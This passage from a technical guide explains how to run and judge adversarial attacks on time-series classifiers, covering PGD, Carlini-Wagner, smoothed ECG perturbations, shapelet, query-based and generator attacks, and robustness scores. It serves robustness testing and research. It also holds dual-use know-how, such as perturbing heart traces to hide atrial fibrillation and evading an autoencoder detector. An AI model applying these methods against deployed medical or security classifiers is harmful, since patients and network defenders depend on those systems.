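PGD is the sensible default for measuring robust accuracy at a fixed budget. It needs one forward and one backward pass for each iteration of each start, so 100 iterations from 10 starts take 1,000 times as much computation as FGSM, or less if the tester stops attacking each signal once its predicted class changes. More iterations eventually stop helping. Gu, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks for Time Series Classification with Local Perturbations*, found that the success rate of their own iterative attack rose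 with the number of iterations and then levelled off. A tester can keep doubling the number of iterations until robust accuracy stops falling.

### The smallest change that works

The Carlini-Wagner attack has no fixed budget. It uses gradient descent to minimise

distance(x, x′) + c · max(margin(x′), −k)

where c sets how much the attack cares about changing the class, and k sets how far past the boundary it should go. While the margin is above −k, the second term pulls the signal towards the other class. Once the margin reaches −k, that term is constant, and the descent only brings the altered signal closer to the original. The attack keeps the closest successful signal it has found.

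If c is too small, the attack ends with the signal still short of the decision boundary. In the two-reading example, with squared L2 distance and k = 0, a c of 0.05 leaves the signal at (0.028, −0.008), where the margin is still 0.11. Any c above about 0.092 can bring it to (0.082, −0.052), which is on the boundary. That point has an L2 size of 0.097, compared with 0.112 for the point the iterative attack found. The tester has to try several values of c, and Hartl and colleagues found that large values also need smaller steps and more iterations. This tends to make Carlini-Wagner the slowest of the four attacks.

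The choice of k depends on what happens to the signal after the attack. Hartl and colleagues used the attack to disguise malicious network traffic, and packet timing picks up some noise between attacker and victim. They therefore set k to 0.2, so that the classifier would classify the altered traffic as harmless with 55 percent confidence instead of 50 percent.

Hartl and colleagues also compared the attacks on their traffic classifier, an LSTM (a recurrent network with a built-in memory). FGSM was the fastest and weakest, and Carlini-Wagner was the strongest, disguising about 80 percent of malicious flows at acceptable distances. To make the comparison fair, they set the budget for FGSM and PGD to the average L-infinity distance of the Carlini-Wagner perturbations. Carlini-Wagner still has an advantage, because it can make larger changes to difficult signals and smaller changes to easy ones.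 But a larger budget did not help PGD much, so this advantage probably doesn't fully explain the difference. Hartl and colleagues attribute the difference to Carlini-Wagner's use of logits instead of the loss.

Carlini-Wagner is the right choice for measuring how far a signal is from being misclassified, or when PGD seems to be stuck. It is less suitable for a fixed L-infinity budget. A tester can count the successes that fall within epsilon, but because the attack minimises L2 rather than L-infinity distance, it may miss signals that PGD would break.

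### The 2019 study of 85 datasets

Ismail Fawaz and colleagues ran the first large test of these attacks on time series, which is now mainly of historical interest. They trained a residual network (ResNet) on each of the 85 datasets then in the UCR archive, the standard public collection of labelled time series. They attacked the test signals with FGSM and the basic iterative method at an epsilon of 0.1, a value taken from work on images, and left the other settings at the software's defaults.

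| Dataset | Drop in accuracy, FGSM (%) | Drop in accuracy, iterative (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Beef (food spectra) | 56.7 | 66.7 |
| FordA (engine noise) | 57.9 | 70.2 |
| SmallKitchenAppliances (power use) | 38.4 | 57.0 |
| Average of all 85 | 43.2 | 56.89 |

These drops are probably in percentage points, not shares of the original accuracy, because Beef has 30 test spectra and both of its drops are multiples of 1/30. Accuracy fell on every dataset except DiatomSizeReduction, the smallest in the archive, where overfitting had already left the network at 30 percent accuracy.

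On the Ham dataset, where the network has to tell Spanish from French dry-cured ham, the iterative attack reduced accuracy from 80 to 21 percent, and this may understate the damage. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues did not use the test labels, so their attack presumably pushed each signal away from the class the network had predicted. For the fifth of the signals that the network had misclassified, this would be a push towards the correct class, since there are only two. Flipping every prediction would therefore leave an accuracy of 20 percent. Because accuracy fell to 21 percent, the attack probably flipped nearly every prediction, and almost none of the signals that were classified correctly before it remained so.

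They also varied epsilon, the perturbation budget, on FordA. The iterative attack drove accuracy almost to zero as the budget grew, but FGSM lost its effect at larger budgets. A larger budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one does, so the network cannot be more robust to a larger one. FGSM was presumably overshooting, as in the two-reading example.

Three of the six datasets hardest to attack contained simulated signals, and datasets of short series were also hard to attack. ItalyPowerDemand, with only 24 readings per signal, was the second hardest, and the signal that Ismail Fawaz and colleagues plotted from it kept its predicted class until epsilon reached 0.3. They reasoned that an attacker can add less perturbation to a series with fewer readings. They suggested that the simulated signals resisted attack because people had designed the classes to be easy to tell apart by eye,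 so changes too small to see could not blur the differences.

A linear model only partly supports the explanation about length. As shown earlier, the shift in the score grows with length if the weights stay the same size. However, a longer signal can also have a larger margin, because more readings count towards the right class. The attack succeeds when epsilon exceeds the margin divided by the sum of the absolute weights. If each reading contributes as much evidence in a long signal as in a short one, the margin and the sum grow proportionally and length makes no difference. Length helps the attacker when the evidence grows more slowly than the number of readings, for example because a long recording contains one informative moment and is otherwise background.

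So the number of readings probably matters less than how thinly the evidence is spread over them. The data can't separate these explanations very well, because the three simulated datasets are also fairly short, at 60 to 128 readings. A better test would record the same events at several sampling rates, train the same network on each version and compare the attack budgets needed to fool the resulting networks.

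### Transfer between architectures

Ismail Fawaz and colleagues also tested the signals they had altered to attack the ResNet on a fully convolutional network (FCN) trained on the same data. Its accuracy fell by 38.2 percent with the FGSM signals and 42.8 percent with the iterative ones. The iterative attack was still stronger, but it lost about a quarter of the effect it had on the ResNet, while FGSM lost about an eighth. One plausible reason is that the iterative attack adapts to details of the ResNet that the FCN doesn't share.

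This was a fairly easy test of transfer because Wang, Yan and Oates proposed both networks in the same paper, and both average the outputs of convolutional filters over time. Transfer from a convolutional network to a transformer, for example, could be much weaker.

*Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020), a survey of work on images, reports that targeted perturbations, which aim for a particular wrong class, did not transfer between deep architectures in a large comparison. This does not protect a two-class model, because any error produces the class the attacker wants. The survey also reports that perturbations that go well past the decision boundary are more likely to transfer than those that barely cross it. Carlini-Wagner with k = 0 is therefore a poor choice for attacking a model through a substitute, and a larger k should work better.

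### The same attacks on newer architectures

The attacks by Baronov and colleagues on newer architectures, mentioned earlier, also show how misleading FGSM can be. The table gives the share of predictions that FGSM and their ten-step attack each changed for an LSTM, PatchTST (a transformer that reads the signal in short patches) and ResCNN (a convolutional network).

| Target | Attack | PowerCons | GunPoint | Strawberry |
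|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | FGSM | 0.361 | 0.533 | 0.824 |
| LSTM | Ten steps | 0.113 | 0.820 | 0.873 |
| PatchTST | FGSM | 0.382 | 0.876 | 0.629 |
| PatchTST | Ten steps | 0.674 | 0.969 | 0.893 |
| ResCNN | FGSM | 0.382 | 0.064 | 0.227 |
| ResCNN | Ten steps | 0.887 | 0.989 | 0.969 |

On GunPoint, FGSM changes 6 percent of ResCNN's predictions, by far the fewest of the three models, and 88 percent of the transformer's. The ten-step attack changes 99 percent of ResCNN's predictions, the most of the three. A tester who chose an architecture using FGSM alone would therefore have picked the one most vulnerable to the ten-step attack. Because the attack budgets are large, at 0.3 to 0.4, the table is better evidence about the attacks than about how the models would handle small noise.

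*Lightweight Defense Against Adversarial Attacks in Time Series Classification* (Han, 2025) used the more common epsilon of 0.1. It attacked InceptionTime, a convolutional network that runs filters of several lengths side by side, on the 128 datasets of the enlarged UCR archive. Accuracy fell from 0.823 to 0.486 under FGSM, 0.453 under the basic iterative method, 0.437 under PGD and 0.446 under Carlini-Wagner.

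These drops of 34 to 39 points are smaller than those of the 2019 ResNet, so InceptionTime may be somewhat more robust. But the archives differ, and the attacks may also have been weak. PGD used 1,000 iterations but lowered accuracy by only 5 points more than FGSM, whereas in 2019 the gap between the iterative attack and FGSM was almost 14 points. On a second network, ResNet18, which Han tested on part of the archive, accuracy was 0.500 under FGSM and 0.495 under PGD. PGD may have stalled, since its thousand steps lowered accuracy by only half a point more than FGSM's single step. Carlini-Wagner did hardly better, at 0.489, so it is unclear whether weak attacks or robust networks explain these results.

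The biggest gap in the evidence is on large pre-trained models. *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?* (2025) covers attacks on six of them, but it reports forecasting errors, which cannot be converted into robust accuracy for classification.

### How a run goes wrong

Most mistakes in running an attack make the model look more robust than it is, and the software usually gives no warning.

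**The steps are too short.** If the step size times the number of iterations is smaller than epsilon, the attack cannot reach the edge of the budget. In the two-reading example, three steps of 0.02 leave the margin at 0.064, and five steps bring it down to −0.044. Han's step of 0.0005 is fine over 1,000 iterations, but over 100 it would cover only half the budget. The tester can detect this by checking the largest change in each altered signal. If that change is below epsilon in every signal, including those still classified correctly, the attack ran out of steps.

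**There are too few restarts.** Runs with different random seeds then break different signals. This may partly explain why the two libraries that Fink and colleagues used disagreed. A signal should count as robust only if it survives every run, and the tester should add restarts until the combined figure stops changing. The starts also need to be far apart. Han drew them from within 0.001 of the original signal, one percent of the budget, which is practically the same as having no random start.

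When a classifier is very confident in a prediction, the gradient of the loss can be so small that it rounds to zero, and the attack then returns the signal unchanged. As a result, the most confident predictions look the most robust, and a larger perturbation budget makes little difference. Replacing the loss with the margin, or running Carlini-Wagner, usually shows whether the robustness was real.

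A related warning sign is an iterative attack that does worse than FGSM. In the table from Baronov and colleagues, FGSM changed 36 percent of the LSTM's predictions on PowerCons and the ten-step attack only 11 percent. Every perturbation that FGSM found was also available to the iterative attack, so the lower figure must come from a weak search. Vanishing gradients are one possible cause, since the gradient must pass back through 144 time steps. Whatever the cause, the tester should keep the classifier's worst result for each signal across all attacks.

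**The attack uses the wrong labels.** If an attack uses the model's own predictions as labels, some signals may be misclassified before the attack and classified correctly after it, as probably happened with Ham. The simplest test uses the true labels and attacks only the signals that the model classifies correctly, because the others already count as failures. A real attacker may not know the true labels, but for these signals the predicted labels are the same.

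**The budget is in the wrong units.** This error can distort the result in either direction, and it happens most often when the attack runs on normalised or padded input. FGSM results are simple to check. The attack moves each of n readings by exactly epsilon, so the perturbation's L2 size should be epsilon times √n, or slightly less if some gradient entries are zero. Gu and colleagues state a budget of 0.25 and report an average L2 size of 15.82 for FGSM on a two-class set of heart traces. That would require signals of about 4,000 readings, but the two-class heart-trace sets in the UCR archive have fewer than 150, so either the budget or the reported distance must be in some other unit. Their success rates, 70 to 91 percent for PGD on three kinds of classifier, are therefore hard to compare with anyone else's.

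A final check catches several of these faults at once. The tester raises epsilon far beyond any plausible value, until the attack could replace the signal with one from another class. Robust accuracy should then fall to zero. If it levels off above zero, the attack is broken, and its results at realistic values of epsilon are unreliable too.

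## Attacks built for signals and attacks without gradients

The standard gradient attacks limit how far each reading may move, but not how neighbouring readings move relative to each other, so the perturbation is often obvious when the signal is plotted. If a slow signal rises by 0.01 per time step, and FGSM with an epsilon of 0.1 pushes one reading up and the next one down, the curve falls by 0.19 between them instead of rising. If the gradient changes sign at many readings, the plot shows a high-frequency jitter, which Dong, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *SWAP*, call a sawtooth. If the sign stays the same over a run of readings, the whole run shifts up or down, and the perturbation looks more like the square waves that Gu and colleagues describe.

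Adversarial changes are harder to see in images than in time series. *TSFool* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2022) changed a single value by about 38 percent in a photograph and in a heart trace. The change was hard to see in the photograph but obvious in the trace.

Attacks designed for signals therefore add other limits. Some limit the roughness of the perturbation. Others limit how much it changes the signal's timing or summary statistics, which readings it may change, or which frequencies it may use. SWAP instead limits how much the model's output changes.

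### Smooth changes to heart traces

*Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2019), an early version of a 2020 *Nature Medicine* study, describes an attack on a 13-layer convolutional network. The network sorted single-lead heart recordings of 9 to 60 seconds into normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation, other rhythms and noise, with 88 percent accuracy. Ordinary PGD produced square-wave shapes that no heart would generate.

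Their smooth attack keeps a list of proposed changes, one for each reading. It smooths the list with five weighted averages, covering between 5 and 19 neighbouring readings. It then adds the mean of the five results to the trace. PGD adjusts the list, with the gradient passing back through the smoothing.

A smaller average, with weights of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, shows why the smoothing has to be inside the attack. It reduces a zigzag of +1, −1, +1, −1 to zero everywhere except at its ends, but leaves a long run of +1 at +1. Smoothing the result after running PGD could therefore erase most of the attack. With the smoothing inside, changes count during the search only if they survive it.

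For traces with atrial fibrillation, the attack counted as successful only if the network classified them as normal, since missing this condition can leave a patient at risk of a stroke. For the other classes, any misclassification counted. The attack succeeded on 74 percent of the test traces that the network had classified correctly. Two clinicians compared 250 altered traces with their originals and judged that, on average, 246.5 pairs belonged to the same class. The attack may therefore have changed the true diagnosis in about 1.4 percent of these pairs, in which case the network's output should have changed too.

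The clinicians also tried to pick out the altered traces, and recognised 95 percent of those made with PGD and 62 percent of the smooth ones. Han and colleagues call the smooth traces indistinguishable from real ones, which slightly overstates the result. If each pair contained one original and one altered trace, guessing would give 50 percent, and the heart-rhythm specialist reached 65 percent.

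They also tested whether such failures are isolated. They added random noise to one altered trace and smoothed the perturbation again, repeating this 1,000 times. The network misclassified every result. Of all the traces they had attacked successfully, 87.6 percent stayed misclassified after such a change. The failures evidently fill whole regions around the altered traces. These tests do not show how often a natural recording would fall in one of those regions, because every variant started from a trace that the network already misclassified.

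According to Medical Xpress' *Deep learning electrocardiogram devices found to be susceptible to adversarial attack* (2020), the researchers accept that an attacker would struggle to use the attack on a real device, because it needs direct access to the data. For a tester, who already has that access, the smooth attack is mainly a way to find errors on plausible traces.

Some direct evidence also suggests that smoothness matches what people notice. *ECGadv* (2019) reports a survey of online workers, most of whom found smoothness-limited changes less noticeable than L2-limited ones. When smoothness-limited changes were compared with changes limited by a mixture of both measures, about 60 percent of the votes favoured smoothness alone. Three cardiologists then labelled 48 traces and gave every altered trace the same label as its original. They thought the small disturbances might come from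 the instrument. The measures Wessell tested on medical professionals did not include smoothness.

Requiring smooth changes can make an attack less successful. Pialla and colleagues built an attack that penalises differences between the changes at neighbouring time steps. When Dong and colleagues ran it on InceptionTime, it succeeded on 32 percent of signals, compared with 37 percent when the attack penalised only the size of the changes. A model that survives a smooth attack may still fail under jagged noise, so the attack measures robustness fairly only if the real disturbances are also smooth.

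### Changes in timing and in statistics

When an attack limits the DTW distance, the best alignment between the original and the altered signal can switch suddenly as the attack changes a reading, and recomputing the alignment at every step is slow. Belkhouja and colleagues avoid both problems by drawing a random alignment and keeping it fixed. The distance then becomes a sum of squared differences between matched readings, which has a simple gradient.

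For the toy signal 0, 1, 0, 0, one alignment matches the original spike to the third time step of the new signal. Minimising the distance along that alignment moves the new signal towards 0, 0, 1, 0, while the rest of the loss moves it towards another class. The DTW distance is never larger than the distance along a fixed alignment, so if that distance is within the budget, the DTW distance is too.

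Different random alignments also produce different altered signals from the same original, so the tester gets a variety of timing errors. For long signals, the method needs much less computation than exact DTW or soft-DTW, a smoothed version of DTW that has a gradient.

Belkhouja and Doppa's statistics-based attack transforms the readings with an optimised polynomial instead of simply adding noise. It is useful if a monitoring system checks the same statistics that the attack has to preserve, because the tester can then examine whether a signal that passes the check can still fool the classifier.

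### Shapelets and the choice of frequencies

A shapelet is a short piece of a signal that separates one class from the others particularly well. For each candidate piece, one measures how closely it matches some part of every training signal, splits the signals at a distance threshold and checks how cleanly the split separates the classes. The 2025 attack by Gu and colleagues, called SFAttack, concentrates its changes on the best shapelet of each class:

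1. It finds the most similar signal from another class and aims for that signal's class.
2. It computes the gradient, keeps the part on the shapelet and shrinks the rest to a tenth of its size.
3. It splits the perturbation into slow and fast waves with a discrete cosine transform, and removes the slowest quarter.
4. It rescales what is left to the previous L2 size, adds a small step to the signal and repeats.

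"Short" is a loose description here, because the shapelets in the experiments covered half of each signal.

The main result is that SFAttack's perturbations are about 17.4 percent smaller in L2 than those of existing attacks, at a success rate similar to that of the best ones. The experiment tested white-box attacks on three classifiers (a temporal convolutional network, InceptionTime and MiniRocket, which feeds fixed filters into a simple classifier) and three UCR datasets of heart traces, gestures and speech sounds. SFAttack's success rate averaged 83.7 percent over the nine combinations. The paper does not explain how the 17.4 percent was calculated, but adding up the smallest L2 size that any of six other attacks reached in each combination and comparing the total with SFAttack's gives 17.3 percent. The reductions in individual combinations range from about 6 to 23 percent.

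The shapelets explain much of this. On the heart traces, with InceptionTime as the target, moving the changes to random segments of the same length raised the L2 size from 13.25 to 15.28, with almost the same success rate. But all the attacks ran at one nominal budget, and none searched for the smallest change that would succeed, so part of the difference may come from how much of the budget each attack used. The budget's units are also unexplained, which is another reason for caution, although this should affect the relative saving less than the absolute sizes.

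SFAttack removes slow waves from the perturbation, while the smooth attack on heart traces removes fast ones. Both groups say their filtering makes the perturbation harder to see. Gu and colleagues reason that people notice a sudden shift in level more than a fast oscillation. They measure success by how little slow content remains, but their filter removes slow content by design, and they did not ask any viewers. The smooth attacks are supported by clinicians and survey answers, so the evidence on visibility favours smoothing, at least on heart traces.

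### What the autocorrelation study found

Frequency matters for reasons besides visibility. *Correlation Analysis of Adversarial Attack in Time Series Classification* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2024) examines which frequencies fool a network most efficiently. Autocorrelation measures how closely a signal resembles a copy of itself shifted by some number of steps, called the lag. It drops within a step or two for jitter but stays high over many steps for a slow wave.

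They gave an attack a related penalty based on the correlation between the original and altered signals. One setting shifted the penalty's weight from short lags to longer ones. They tried ten values of this setting on each of the 128 datasets in the UCR archive, with InceptionTime as the classifier. The attack's success fell gradually as the weight moved to longer lags. They took this as a sign that the network relies more on local detail than on the overall course of the signal.

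That inference is rather indirect. A clearer follow-up experiment modified an existing attack, SWAP, by adding a penalty on the slowly varying part of the perturbation.

| Network | Success without penalty | Success with penalty | L2 without | L2 with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionTime | 0.736 | 0.738 | 1.060 | 0.740 |
| LSTM-FCN | 0.726 | 0.729 | 1.150 | 0.645 |
| MACNN | 0.580 | 0.594 | 0.831 | 0.489 |
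| ResNet18 | 0.907 | 0.908 | 0.501 | 0.323 |
| TS2V | 0.651 | 0.653 | 1.361 | 0.855 |

The fast perturbations were 30 to 44 percent smaller and worked slightly more often. The smallest perturbation may well be the most jagged, so a tester who looks for the smallest change that flips a class will not always find the least visible one.

Li and colleagues also conclude that models built to use global information resist attacks better, citing TS2V as the example. Their results only partly support this. TS2V needs larger changes than MACNN, a convolutional network with attention, but MACNN has the lower success rate in both columns of the table. Under PGD the two are practically equal, at 0.508 for TS2V and 0.513 for MACNN. Only one of the five networks is a global model, and the networks differ in many other ways, so it is unclear whether global information is what helps. A fairer test would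 be to train the same architecture with and without a reliance on long-range patterns, then attack both versions.

In the study of biomedical signals described earlier, attacks between 0 and 5 hertz did the most damage, so fast changes are not always the most dangerous. The studies used different signals and measured different things, and the most dangerous band probably depends on which frequencies carry the information that separates a dataset's classes. It seems best to run a frequency-limited attack in several bands and see in which ones the classifier fails.

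### Pushing the runner-up class into first place

SWAP only exchanges the ranks of the two most likely classes, which is enough to change the prediction. Some earlier attacks picked a wrong class at random and pushed its probability towards one, which can take a lot of noise if the model assigns that class a very low probability.

SWAP adds the two highest probabilities and splits the sum, giving 48 percent to the former winner and 52 percent to the runner-up. In the earlier example with probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, the targets become 0.437, 0.473 and 0.090. Gradient descent then changes the signal until the model's probabilities are close to these targets, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two match exactly.

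Dong and colleagues tested SWAP on InceptionTime and the UCR archive, limiting the change in each reading to 0.1. SWAP changed the prediction for 53.4 percent of signals, compared with 45.2 percent for FGSM and 43.5 percent for the basic iterative method. The advertised 18 percent improvement is therefore relative, equal to about 8 percentage points. SWAP's successful perturbations were also smaller, with an average L2 size of 0.77, compared with 1.98 for FGSM and 1.13 for the iterative method.

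The comparison probably favors SWAP somewhat. The iterative method did worse than FGSM, so its search was probably weak, and the experiment left out Carlini-Wagner, which also targets the strongest competing class. On datasets with two classes, the runner-up is the only other class, so choosing it as the target cannot help. SWAP looks most useful as an extra attack that takes little compute on problems with many classes.

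### Imitating a model that hides its gradients

Karim and colleagues attacked a classifier, the target, through a substitute. They first had the target classify a set of signals. In the black-box version, the attacker sees only the class it returns. They then trained a small convolutional network, the student, to reproduce the target's outputs, and trained a generator network to alter signals so that the student returned a chosen class. A penalty kept the mean squared change low. Finally, they gave the altered signals to the target and counted an attack as successful only if the target had classified the unaltered signal correctly.

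The attack works even if the target has no gradients. The paper tests it on a nearest-neighbour classifier based on dynamic time warping (DTW) and on a convolutional network, using 42 UCR datasets of sensor and medical signals, and reports successes on every dataset.

The number of successes depended heavily on the chosen class. On the dataset Trace, aiming for class 1 produced no successes in three of the four combinations of target and attacker knowledge, while aiming for class 2 produced between 1 and 37 in every combination. Testing only class 1 would have made these classifiers look safe, so a tester should aim for each class in turn or let the attack choose the easiest.

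The changes were not always small. In the black-box attack on the convolutional network, the mean squared change on ChlorineConcentration was 0.269. If the signals have a standard deviation of one, as most in the archive do, a typical reading moved by about half a standard deviation. Such an attack shows that errors transfer from the student to the target, but gives little evidence about robustness to small noise.

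Imitation is also much less effective in some settings. In *Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Time Series Classification*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023) attacked five networks trained on UWave, a set of gestures in eight classes. The attack through a substitute reached the chosen class only 10.9 percent of the time on average. They attribute this to recurrent, convolutional and attention-based networks behaving so differently that one substitute can't mimic them all. A low success rate through a substitute may therefore only mean that the substitute was poor.

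### Finding a few positions by querying

An attacker without access to gradients can instead query the target model directly. If the model returns class scores, the attacker can change the signal slightly and estimate the gradient from the change in score. Changing all readings at once takes fewer queries than changing them one at a time, but can give a misleading estimate.

For example, let the score be the product of two readings, 3 and 1. The true slopes are 1 for the first reading and 3 for the second. Nudging the first up and the second down by a small amount h changes the score by about −2h, which the usual estimate turns into slopes of −2 and 2, so the first has the wrong sign. Nudging both up gives slopes of 4 and 4, and averaging the two estimates gives the true slopes, 1 and 3. With hundreds of readings, averaging out the errors takes many more queries. This is a particular problem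 for recurrent and attention-based networks, which contain many products between values.

Nudging one reading at a time gives the right answer here, but a UWave signal has 315 time steps and three channels, so a single gradient would take 945 nudges. The attack by Ding and colleagues, BlackTreeS, spends its queries on a few positions instead:

1. It divides the signal into large regions and nudges each region as a block.
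2. It keeps the regions where the score changes most, splits them into smaller ones and repeats until it reaches single positions.
3. It estimates the slope separately at about 20 of these positions and changes only them.
4. If the class has not changed to the chosen one, it searches for more positions, up to a total of 100.

Against an LSTM on UWave, BlackTreeS reached the attacker's chosen class for 27.3 percent of signals, compared with 19.3 percent for the best existing black-box attacks. The test set had only 88 signals, so these rates correspond to 24 and 17 signals. The attacks differed far more in how often they were detected. The detector was an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and rebuild normal signals, and it flagged signals that it rebuilt badly. It caught 6.8 percent of BlackTreeS's signals and 90.9 percent of those from AutoZOOM, one of the two attacks that tied at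 19.3 percent.

The choice of positions matters a lot. Replacing the tree search with random positions lowered average success over the five networks from 57.5 to 27.5 percent and raised detection from 14.3 to 49.8 percent.

A change that gets past an autoencoder can still be visible. An isolated spike of 0.3 might be easy to see on a smooth curve but add little to the total reconstruction error. The detector in this experiment also stayed fixed, and one trained to look for isolated spikes would probably catch more attacks.

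BlackTreeS also did better than white-box PGD, which reached the chosen class for only 21.6 percent of signals with the LSTM and 41.6 percent on average. An attack with access to the gradients should do at least as well as one without them at the same budget, so either PGD got stuck or BlackTreeS made larger changes. The published algorithm clips each update but not the total change, so BlackTreeS may have exceeded the stated budget of 0.3 for both attacks.

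### Moving towards a signal the model already gets wrong

TSFool, from Wang and colleagues, is an attack on recurrent networks. They argue that the loop in these networks blocks most of the gradient. This is overstated, since gradient attacks work on LSTMs, but TSFool's way of avoiding the gradient is still interesting.

TSFool first builds a simplified copy of the network, a table of states and transitions that groups inputs by their raw values. It then looks for signals that the copy classifies correctly and the network does not. Such a signal looks like a normal member of its class. TSFool takes the most similar signal of the same class that the network classifies correctly, and moves it towards the misclassified one until it is almost at the decision boundary. It then adds a little noise at random time steps to push the signal across.

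On ten UCR datasets, TSFool had a success rate of 87.8 percent, compared with 76.8 percent for PGD. Its changes averaged 4.6 percent of the range of the data, compared with 22.7 percent for PGD. Two query-based attacks made smaller changes, of 3.0 and 3.9 percent, but took 9 and 12 seconds per signal, while TSFool took 0.02 seconds.

Wang and colleagues also propose the camouflage coefficient, which measures how well an altered signal blends in with its original class. Suppose the signal is 3 from the centre of its own class and 4 from the centre of the class the model returns, and members of both classes are on average 2 from their centres. Dividing each distance by that average gives relative distances of 1.5 and 2, and the coefficient is their ratio, 0.75. A coefficient below 1 means the signal is still closer to its own class. TSFool averaged 0.81 and PGD 0.99. The measure is a useful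 check on whether the true class has changed, although a class centre means little if the class contains several quite different shapes.

TSFool's success rate can't be converted into robust accuracy for the full test set, because TSFool picks signals that lie near known errors and can make a whole batch of altered signals from one original. Wang and colleagues also built an extended version without this selection.

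### Training a network to produce the attacks

GENADA, which Baronov and colleagues published in August 2026, trains a generator to attack one target classifier. The generator takes a signal and returns a perturbation of the same length, scaled to stay within epsilon. Training adjusts the generator's weights to make the target make mistakes, while the target's own weights stay fixed. The trained generator produces each attack in a single pass, and an iterative version applies it several times.

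The paper describes this as a black-box setting, but the basic version needs the target's gradients to train the generator, though not afterward. Another version learns from a stored set of perturbations made by a ten-step gradient attack. It doesn't use the target's gradients itself, but making the stored set requires computing them once. It also tends to inherit the weaknesses of the attack it copies.

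The ten-step attack changed more predictions than either version of GENADA in six of the nine combinations of three datasets and three targets. GENADA did better in the other three, and it was faster once trained. Its results use the best generator for each case, so a tester with a single generator can expect it to change somewhat fewer predictions.

The most informative case is the LSTM on PowerCons, where the ten-step attack had done worse than FGSM. Iterative GENADA changed 67 percent of the predictions, about six times as many as the ten-step attack. A trained generator can therefore be used to check a gradient attack that seems stuck, and it is convenient for attacking a very large number of signals.

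### Which attacks belong in a test

A well-run white-box attack remains the main measure of robust accuracy, and the most useful attack to add depends on the threat model. The smooth attack is a good choice for slow physical disturbances, and the warping-based attack for uncertain timing. A query-based attack suits a public service that returns scores, provided its query limit matches the service's. If the service returns only classes, a substitute model is the more natural option. If a recurrent network seems surprisingly robust to PGD, BlackTreeS or GENADA may show whether PGD failed to find adversarial examples that exist.

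The published success rates are a poor guide to which attack is strongest, because they count different things.

| Attack | Reported success | Limit on the change | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth attack, Han and colleagues | 74% | 10 in the recording's units | A correctly classified trace gets another class (fibrillation must become "normal") |
| SFAttack, Gu and colleagues | 83.7% | Nominally 0.25, unit unclear | The prediction differs from the true class |
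| SWAP, Dong and colleagues | 53.4% | 0.1 at any reading | The prediction changes |
| BlackTreeS on an LSTM, Ding and colleagues | 27.3% | Nominally 0.3, at most 100 positions | The model returns one chosen class out of eight |
| TSFool, Wang and colleagues | 87.8% | No fixed limit | A generated signal fools the network |
| GENADA, Baronov and colleagues | 18.5 to 97.3% | 0.3 to 0.4 at any reading | The prediction changes, with two classes |

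BlackTreeS has the lowest rate in the table and probably the hardest task, since it must make the model predict one particular class without access to its gradients. SFAttack's definition may also count signals that the model misclassified before the attack.

The same attack can have very different success rates in different studies. SWAP succeeded on 53.4 percent of signals in the 2023 study and on 73.6 percent in the 2024 autocorrelation study. Both studies used InceptionTime and the UCR archive, and they share authors. The later study used different software and fewer attack iterations, and its successful perturbations were larger, with an average L2 size of 1.06 instead of 0.77. To find the best attack on a given classifier, a tester has to run them all on the same correctly classified signals, check every altered signal against the same limits, and plot success against the size of the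 change.

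## Scoring robustness, hardening the model and testing again

For each correctly classified signal, the tester records the size of the smallest perturbation that changed its class, or infinity if no attack succeeded. Carlini-Wagner searches for the smallest perturbation directly, while PGD has to be run at several perturbation budgets. The common robustness scores all summarise these sizes, and each omits different information.

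### Scoring six signals

Suppose six correctly classified signals have smallest successful perturbations of 0.02, 0.04, 0.06, 0.10, 0.30 and none found.

| Score | Calculation | Value | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy at 0.05 | Share of signals that no change up to 0.05 breaks | 4 of 6, or 67% | Whether the survivors fail at 0.06 or never |
| Robust accuracy at 0.10 | The same, up to 0.10 | 2 of 6, or 33% | How small a change breaks the other four |
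| Attack success rate at 0.10 | Share of signals that the attack breaks | 4 of 6, or 67% | How many signals the model got wrong before the attack |
| Median smallest perturbation | Halfway between 0.06 and 0.10 | 0.08 | How fragile the weakest signals are |
| Adversarial Robustness Score | Mean of 0.02, 0.04 and 0.06 | 0.04 | Everything about the stronger half |

On a full test set, signals that the model already misclassifies count as failures in robust accuracy. If we added two such signals to the example, robust accuracy at 0.05 would be 4 of 8, or 50 percent.

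A curve of robust accuracy against epsilon shows much more. Here it drops in steps, to 83 percent at 0.02, 67 at 0.04, 50 at 0.06, 33 at 0.10 and 17 at 0.30. The curve is most useful for comparing two models whose curves cross. If three of a second model's six signals fail at 0.045, one fails at 0.20, one fails at 0.30 and one never fails, that model is worse than the first at a budget of 0.05 (50 percent against 67) and better at 0.10 (50 percent against 33). The curve still doesn't show which signals fail, so it helps to draw one for each class. At CERN, for example, missing real channeling and reporting false channeling have different consequences.

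Attack success rate is the least standardised of these scores. Suppose a model classifies 90 of 100 signals correctly, and an attack makes it misclassify 45 of those 90 without changing its wrong predictions for the other ten. The success rate is 50 percent if only the signals it first classified correctly are counted. Li and colleagues divide all misclassified altered signals by all altered signals, which gives 55 percent. Kocal and colleagues divide the number of changed predictions by all signals, which gives 45 percent.

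Robust accuracy has a similar problem, because Fink and colleagues count every window whose prediction stays the same under attack, even if that prediction was wrong to begin with. Their network misclassified about 18 of 296 windows before any attack, so counting only correct predictions could lower its robust accuracy from 0.794 to as little as 0.733. The true value is probably nearer 0.794, because misclassified windows tend to lie close to a decision boundary and change class easily.

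Hartl and colleagues proposed the Adversarial Robustness Score for their network-traffic classifier. They wanted a score that ignores signals no attack can break, as the median does, but also reflects how the distances below the median are spread. The score becomes infinite when the attacker can break fewer than half the signals. In the example, if the signals at 0.06, 0.10 and 0.30 became unbreakable, the score would be infinite, although a change of 0.02 would still break one signal in six. The score was infinite for one kind of port scan in their data because the classifier always caught at least 66 percent of these scans, but up to a third might still have slipped through. In such cases they suggest reporting the share of signals the attacker broke.

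Many studies report the average size of successful perturbations, which can fall even when a model becomes more robust. In the example, the average for the five broken signals is 0.104. If the signal at 0.30 became unbreakable, the average would fall to 0.055, making the model look more fragile.

### What a failed attack leaves open

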